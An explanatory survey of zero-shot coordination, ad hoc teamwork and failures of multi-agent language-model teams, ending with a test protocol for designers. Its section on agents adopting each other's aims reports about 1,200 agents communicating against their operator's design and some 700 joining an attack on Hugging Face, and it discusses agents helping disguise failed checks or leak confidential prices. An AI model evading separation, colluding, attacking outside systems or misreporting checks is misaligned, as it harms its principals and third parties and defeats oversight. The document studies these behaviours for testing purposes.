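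Strangers who meet only once have no time to learn. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe two strangers who each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both choose the same one. The nine levers are indistinguishable, so strangers who each pick one of them at random match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both choose the tenth lever, they earn 0.9.

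Agents that train together instead settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1.0 with each other, but they usually earn nothing with agents from another training run. The tenth lever is a better choice than a random pick from the nine even if few strangers choose it, as long as more than about 11% do.

### Other-play

Other-play is a training method that leads agents to the tenth lever:

1. List the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that change nothing important. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers.
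2. In each training episode, draw a separate random relabelling for each agent.
3. Let the agents play the same game, each seeing it under its own labels.
4. Train them on the team's reward as usual.

If a policy always picks "lever 3", the two agents now pull different levers eight times out of nine. The tenth lever keeps its label in every relabelling, so choosing it always earns 0.9.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, where players give each other hints about their hidden cards and the top score is 25. The symmetries in this game are the ways of swapping the card colours. Agents from ordinary self-play, in which a policy trains with copies of itself, scored 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged. When the agents also learned to predict whether a card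 was playable, other-play raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Other-play requires the designer to know the symmetries, and it still leaves some arbitrary choices. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that stays the same when colours are swapped. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that other-play can also end in a tie between incompatible policies. Suppose two agents score only if they choose the same lever, and two identical levers are worth 1.0 and a third is worth 0.5. Picking one of the identical levers at random earns 0.5 on average,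 and so does agreeing on the third, so separately trained agents may choose differently. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule that solves the formal problem. But they point out that this research set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, and conclude that the formal problem does not capture the research's aims.

### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, address arbitrary codes directly by controlling what agents read into each other's actions:

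1. Start with a base policy that acts at random.
2. Train a model that estimates the hidden state from what an agent has seen, on the assumption that all past actions came from the base policy.
3. To value an action, draw a hidden state from this model, apply the action there, and simulate how the partner would continue under the new policy.
4. Train the new policy on these simulated results. This gives level 1.
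5. Use level 1 as the base policy for level 2, and repeat.

At level 1, an agent assumes that its partner's past actions were random, so it learns nothing from its partner's choice of action. It still uses the facts that the action reveals, such as the colour of a card, and it expects its partner to act sensibly from now on. At level 2, an agent assumes that past actions came from a level-1 player, so it can infer, for example, that a partner who passed up a good move probably had a reason.

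In a small game that illustrates the difference, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on, quit for 1 point, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Bob can guess the pet, which earns the team 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or quit for half a point. Agents trained by self-play use the light to signal the pet, but half of them use it to mean "cat" and half "dog", so pairs of strangers score 10 or −10 about equally often. At level 1 of off-belief learning, the light means nothing, so Alice gives up the 5 points to show Bob the pet, and they reliably earn 5. An agent that expects its partner to act at random in the future, as well as in the past, quits for 1 point.

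The table gives average Hanabi scores from Hu and colleagues' 2021 comparison. The last column gives scores for play with a bot trained to imitate people's games.

| Method | With itself | Cross-play | With the imitation bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

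Level 1 gives up about three points when it plays with itself because it has no conventions, but it scores almost as well with strangers from other training runs. Level 4 recovers the three points, and its conventions carry over to other runs because every run builds them in the same order from the same random start. These conventions do not help much with a partner whose conventions have a different origin, as the last column shows. The method also cannot adapt to a partner during a game, and when players move at the same time, the designer has to impose an artificial order on their moves.

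### Ad hoc teamwork

Other-play and off-belief learning work best when the stranger's designer has used the same method. Ad hoc teamwork does not assume a shared method. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as collaborating with new teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to Stone and co-authors in 2010.

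The main method is to keep a set of partner types, infer which type the partner is, and respond to it. In the earlier example, two agents earn 10 by loading van A together, 6 by loading van B together, and nothing if they go to different vans. Suppose there are two equally common types of partner, one that goes to A 90% of the time and one that goes to B 90% of the time. On the first day, going to A is worth 5 on average and going to B is worth 3, so the agent goes to A. If the partner goes to B, the probability that it is the B type rises to 0.9. Going to A is then worth 1.8 and going to B is worth 4.9, so the agent should follow its partner to B, even though the team would earn more if both went to A.

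If the real partner matches no type in the set, the agent can become confident in a wrong one. Adding a type that chooses at random slows this down, because a partner who fits none of the others will gradually look more like the random type.

The partner may go to B out of habit, or because it earns something extra there. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of work on ad hoc teamwork assumes that all teammates share one reward function and differ only in style. An agent built on that assumption would attribute the choice of B to habit. It could test this by proposing A. A partner acting out of habit has no reason to refuse, but one that earns an extra 5 at B might. If the partner does earn the extra 5, the team would do better at B, with 11.

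### Recent results with new partners

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a helper for people building houses in Minecraft. The helper cannot see which of more than 10^400 possible plans the person is following. A helper trained with PPO built almost none of the house, so *AssistanceZero* trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and the helper used those predictions to search ahead. With a simulated person and houses it had not seen in training, this helper built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for a helper trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the human expert.

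The choice of simulated person for training made a large difference. Models of people that only pursued the goal built much faster than real people and predicted their moves poorly. The best model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions from five people. So a designer with little data on real partners can still improve on the assumption that they act optimally.

The usual way to prepare an agent for strangers is to train it with many different partners. One method uses a pool of partners that were trained independently. According to *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library that compares such methods, the agent can then do well with strangers who resemble the pool, but the pool may not vary enough. Other methods look for a small set of partners that covers the important differences, or create new partners that target the agent's current weaknesses.

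Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that partner variety alone is not enough, because agents also have to discover good ways of working together when rewards are rare. Their method rewards agents for influencing teammates in ways that lead to this kind of cooperation. It beat the alternatives in Overcooked, including in a 30-person study that teamed two humans with one machine. But Tessera and colleagues found that memory did not help in Overcooked, so success there may be weak evidence that a method works with partners who have private information.

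More variety can also stop helping. In *One Policy, Many Bodies*, a 2026 study of robots that move objects together, agents trained with 20 different bodies succeeded with unseen bodies 78.0% of the time. The rate rose to 86.3% with 80 bodies and 89.8% with 320, but was 89.5% with 640. The total amount of training stayed the same, so with 640 bodies the agents had less practice with each. The result may not carry over to partners that differ in their conventions rather than their bodies.

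To test whether an agent can work with unfamiliar partners, a designer should keep whole families of partners out of training. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) trains agents with partners that learned by reinforcement learning and tests them with hand-written ones. It checks that the families differ by counting how often two policies choose different actions in the same state. That count can miss the differences that matter most. Two partners may agree in 99 states out of 100 and differ only in which van they load, yet an agent that suits one will score nothing with the other. The designer should therefore also check the score for each pair of partners, because an average over all pairs can hide a few that fail completely.

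## Test teams of language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write and follow instructions. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and feeding the tools' output back to it. They often assign several agents to one job, sometimes using copies of a single model in different roles.

A language-model agent's objective is a text such as "add this feature and coordinate with your partner", rather than a utility function, and it contains no value for k. How much weight the agent gives a colleague's success depends on this wording and on the model's training, so a designer can only infer the weight from the agent's behavior. The agent's information is its context, the text it can currently read, which includes its instructions, its messages and the output of its own tools. A colleague's context often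 contains a fact that the agent lacks, which a single message could supply.

When a team of language-model agents fails, the designer needs to find out whether the agents cared too little about the team, lacked information, misjudged each other or followed incompatible plans. A higher cooperation weight would fix only the first problem.

### What goes wrong in practice

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of teams doing programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. The teams ran on seven software frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Most used models from the GPT-4 family or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Experts read 150 records to identify 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the full collection.

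| Group of failures | Share of all failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%) |
| Agents out of step with each other | 32.3% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), withholding information (0.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | missing, incomplete or wrong checks (17.3%) |

In one record, a supervisor agent asked a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. Only the second agent had read the app's documentation, which said that logging in required a phone number. It reported that the login had failed but not why, the supervisor did not ask, and they kept trying. Both agents already wanted the login to work, so giving more weight to each other's objectives (a higher k) would not have changed the outcome.

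The list has no entry for agents that care too little about the team, so the counts cannot rule that out as a cause of failure. But the most common failures, such as repeating finished steps, would hurt a fully cooperative team just as much. Some also had simple fixes. In a simulated software company, for example, the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive's consent, and giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%.

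A later analysis of the same records, *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), found that agents were out of step with each other at least once in 53.3% of them. It models each handover of work as going wrong independently with probability q, so that a job with h handovers has a

1 − (1 − q)^h

chance of at least one failure. Its estimates for two frameworks imply a q of roughly 5% to 7%. At 6%, a job with ten handovers would go wrong somewhere 46% of the time. Cutting the number of handovers can therefore help as much as improving the agents.

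### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study groups whose members each know something the others don't. The facts that everyone knows point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the rest. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks.

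In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter ready and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the reason the tunnel to East Town is blocked. North Hill, which people can still reach by car, is the right choice, but nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

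Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, teams whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best team, which used copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, 31 points below a single copy with all the facts. Models that reasoned better individually did not reliably make better teams, and versions of GPT-5 did little better in teams than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

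People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts.

Li and colleagues then changed the instructions for GPT-4.1 on three tasks:

| Instruction to the team | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Be cooperative | 20% |
| Be very cooperative | 24% |
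| The agents' information differs | 37% |
| Share all your information | 47% |

Asking for more cooperation made a four-point difference, which is within the margin of error for three tasks. Telling the agents that their information differed helped more. An agent that wants the team to succeed will still keep quiet about the dam if it wrongly assumes that everyone knows about it, and the team may then fail because the others lack that information.

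Li and colleagues tested whether the agents could use the facts once they had them by making every agent disclose everything in its first message. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. The 18 tasks were harder for the teams than the three in the table, so we can't compare 92.6% directly with the 47% for agents that were only told to share.

A milder procedure, in which the agents are not told that their facts differ, worked almost as well. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. This raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 72.7%.

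Longer discussions and larger groups did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 scored 23% after 15 rounds and 13% after 20, though the drop could be due to chance. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had only five tasks each. *Consilience* (2026), which builds on this work, also concludes that more agents or more rounds do not guarantee better reasoning.

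Adding a dissenter helps some models and harms others. Instructing one of the four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. A designer who uses a dissenter should therefore test its effect again after changing the model.

### Agents that use different coordinates

*The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each received a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. The maps marked the hidden squares, so the agents knew which squares they couldn't see, unlike the agents in HiddenBench, who didn't know what information they lacked. Each pair's score was the fraction of the route it completed, so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route scored 0.75.

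The experiment had two controls. In one, a single agent received the full map, and in the other, it received both incomplete maps. About a third of the models did worse with the two incomplete maps, which shows that combining them was difficult in itself. Nearly all the models did even worse when two copies of the model had to work together. This second drop is due to collaboration, because the single agent had the same split information.

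Some pairs had mismatched conventions. In one pair of Grok-3 agents, one wrote coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. Neither noticed at first, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same in either order. OpenAI's o3, which did well in pairs, opened by defining its notation and asking for specific missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini could also solve the mazes alone, but its opening message explained only the map's symbols, and it did much worse in pairs.

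The agent that spoke first strongly influenced the result. Letting a stronger model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap. Those messages established a shared notation that the weaker model could follow. A designer can get some of the same benefit by prescribing the notation.

A follow-up, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), uses a prompt stating that the agents must communicate and that together they know enough to solve the maze. The agents therefore don't have to discover that they are missing information, but they still have to agree on what their words mean.

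### Pairs of programmers

Agents can write matching plans and still produce work that doesn't fit together. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, working on its own copy of the code and exchanging messages with its partner. A pair succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features.

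Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Khatua and colleagues also tested MiniMax-M2 and two smaller Qwen models. The gap between pairs and single agents was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Messages significantly reduced editing conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly raise any model's success rate. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, divided about equally among plans, questions and updates. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed which values their code should use. Early planning helped avoid conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan and in 51.5% of the others.

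Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner would not carry it out. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26%, communication broke down, for instance because an agent did not answer a question. Most of these failures therefore happened after the agents had exchanged plans.

The results don't fully rule out low concern for the partner as an explanation. Each agent's instructions described only its own feature, while the score required both, so an agent could have assumed it wasn't responsible for its partner's feature. Khatua and colleagues found that better prompts helped only marginally, which makes this explanation less likely. A direct test would be to tell some pairs that their own feature earns nothing unless their partner's also works.

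On 46 of the easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If every added agent brought another feature that had to work, some of this fall would occur even without coordination problems. If agents each succeed independently 83% of the time, two will both succeed 69% of the time and four will all succeed 47% of the time, which is still well above the observed 30%.

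### When a team beats one agent

If one agent can read all the facts, the designer may not need a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The study used nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change in that rate for the best and worst kinds of team.

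| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change over all teams and tasks was −0.3%. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately, and a coordinating agent combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned the lookup to one agent, checking the visible inventory to a second and crafting to a third, and it used up its budget on messages. The plan was bad, although no agent lacked information or concern for the others.

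Kim and colleagues report that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, even in their own results. The best team beat the single agent at office work, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, but hardly improved on it at command-line work, where one agent succeeded 34% of the time. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to matter more than the single agent's success rate. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per setting.

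Larger teams also use more computation. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams that built web applications processed the least text per agent when they had about eight agents. With more agents than that, both the text per agent and the total increased. These figures measure only computation, so they do not show that eight agents build the best applications.

### Newer models and separate owners

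The hidden-profile, maze and programming results mostly cover models from 2025. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied newer models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Grok 4.6. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios. Each agent had its own documents and tools and worked for its own principal (a person or organisation).

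Agents could look up their colleagues in a directory, but they often contacted nobody unless the task text said which documents a colleague held. One agent working on an antitrust case wrote that it had not been given an expert's report, which was in the files of a colleague it had never contacted. The legal scenarios were cooperative, so a conflict of interest does not explain the lack of contact. The newer models still did not look for missing facts on their own, although we cannot infer their HiddenBench scores from these runs.

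Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case in which an agent checked a colleague's factual claim against a source. If one agent wrongly said that it couldn't access something, the others believed it and stopped trying. Khatua and colleagues suspect the opposite problem in programming, where agents may have learned to distrust claims that they can't verify. Messages that the receiver can check would help with both problems. A programming agent can paste the line it changed, and a research agent can attach the page it quotes.

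When principals have different interests, a single team score may not show how well an agent served its own principal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a product and the seller would accept 60. Any price in between gives a total gain of 40, so a buyer's agent at k = 1 has no reason to refuse a price of 95, although the buyer would much rather pay 65. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend judging each agent against its own principal's instructions. The buyer should decide whether the agent counts the seller's gain at all.

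### Stating the weight in words

In a few experiments, researchers tell language models how much to value others, usually by specifying a social value orientation. Psychologists measure this orientation by asking people to divide money between themselves and someone else, and express the result as an angle. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) assigned such angles to players of Port of Mars, a game in which players must keep a settlement running. An angle of 0° means caring only about one's own reward, and 90° means caring only about the average reward of the others.

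If we use the angle θ to weight the agent's own reward by cos θ and the others' average by sin θ, then in a group of n agents

k = tan θ / (n − 1)

An angle of 45° means k = 1 in a pair but k = 1/4 in a group of five, so a designer who keeps the same wording as the team grows may be lowering the weight on each colleague.

Players with lower angles rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered, so the instruction affected their behaviour. But the paper suggests that the models may have cooperative habits that a prompt cannot fully override, in which case the weight an agent gives to others' objectives can differ from the weight specified in its prompt.

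*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game with the larger share or pass and let the total grow. As the title indicates, models conditioned on Social Value Orientation played more like people, which is a different aim from achieving the highest team welfare.

Instructions that sound altruistic can also specify the wrong goal. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents lived off a shared resource. The altruistic agents started with norms such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", while the selfish ones aimed to maximise their catch. With smaller models, the selfish groups often survived longer because the altruistic ones sometimes harvested too little and starved. This result doesn't support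 a lower k, because the altruistic agents were given a rule about the lake, whereas an agent that gave full weight to everyone's welfare would want the group to eat.

### When agents adopt each other's aims

An agent can also care about its colleagues in a way that its principal would not accept. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on the software company Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

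If an agent asks a colleague to help disguise a failed check, the help may do a lot for the agent's task and still harm everyone whose welfare counts. Someone who measured only how much agents help each other would give high marks to a group that provided such help. The utilities in team welfare should therefore represent the interests of the principals and of anyone else the designer has decided to count. An agent's wish to pass its test or finish its task should not be added as a separate term.

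Even with the right utilities, an agent may misjudge what its principal wants. The designer should also set limits that no weight can override, such as which systems the agent may use and which information it may pass on. Lowering k is a poor substitute for these limits, because it also makes agents less willing to help with legitimate work.

### A test protocol

The designer can adapt the controls from these studies to the team's own tasks. The first comparison uses the same tasks, model and total computing budget in three conditions:

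| Condition | What each agent knows at the start | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | everything | 80% |
| Sharing team | everything | 72% |
| Split team | its own part | 45% |

The 8-point gap between the single agent and the sharing team measures what the team loses by working separately, since both have all the facts. That loss includes the effects of conflicting plans and the budget used for messages. If the sharing team does better than the single agent, dividing the work helps. The 27-point gap between the two teams measures what the agents lose by failing to pool their facts. If some facts must stay private, the sharing team should receive only those that the agents may pass on. Otherwise, the gap will include losses from correctly withholding private facts.

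With 200 tasks per condition, the 8-point gap has a standard error of up to about 4 points and could be partly chance.

The designer can then look for the cause:

1. **Measure the weight.** Give the agent choices in which it knows all the gains. Suppose helping is worth 3 to the agent and 7 to a colleague, and the agent takes an outside offer only when the offer exceeds 6.5. Its choices then imply k = 3.5/7 = 1/2, whatever its prompt says.
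2. **Vary the stated weight.** Tell the agents to count a colleague's gain at nothing, at half or in full, and repeat both the choices and the split-team test. If the weight in their choices rises but the team's score does not, low concern was not the problem. If the weight does not move, the wording has failed, and the test shows nothing about the value of cooperation.
3. **Make the agents disclose their facts.** If the split team then scores as well as the sharing team, the agents can use the facts but do not volunteer them. The two rounds of facts and objections from HiddenBench are a cheap remedy to try.
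4. **Ask for predictions.** Before each important step, have every agent write down privately what it thinks its partner knows and will do. Wrong predictions after clear messages indicate poor inference.
5. **Impose one plan.** Prescribe the notation, the division of work and the values that both parts must use. If this closes the gap, the agents' plans did not match.
6. **Swap partners.** Pair each model with copies of itself and with other models, and change who speaks first. If two models each score 70% with their own copies but 40% together, they probably rely on different conventions.
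7. **Include an improper request.** In a closed test environment, let a colleague ask the agent to reveal a confidential price or to mark a failed check as passed. Record how often the agent agrees at each stated weight, and score the answer against its principal's instructions. If a higher weight improves the team's results but also makes the agent agree more often, the designer needs firmer limits before using that weight.
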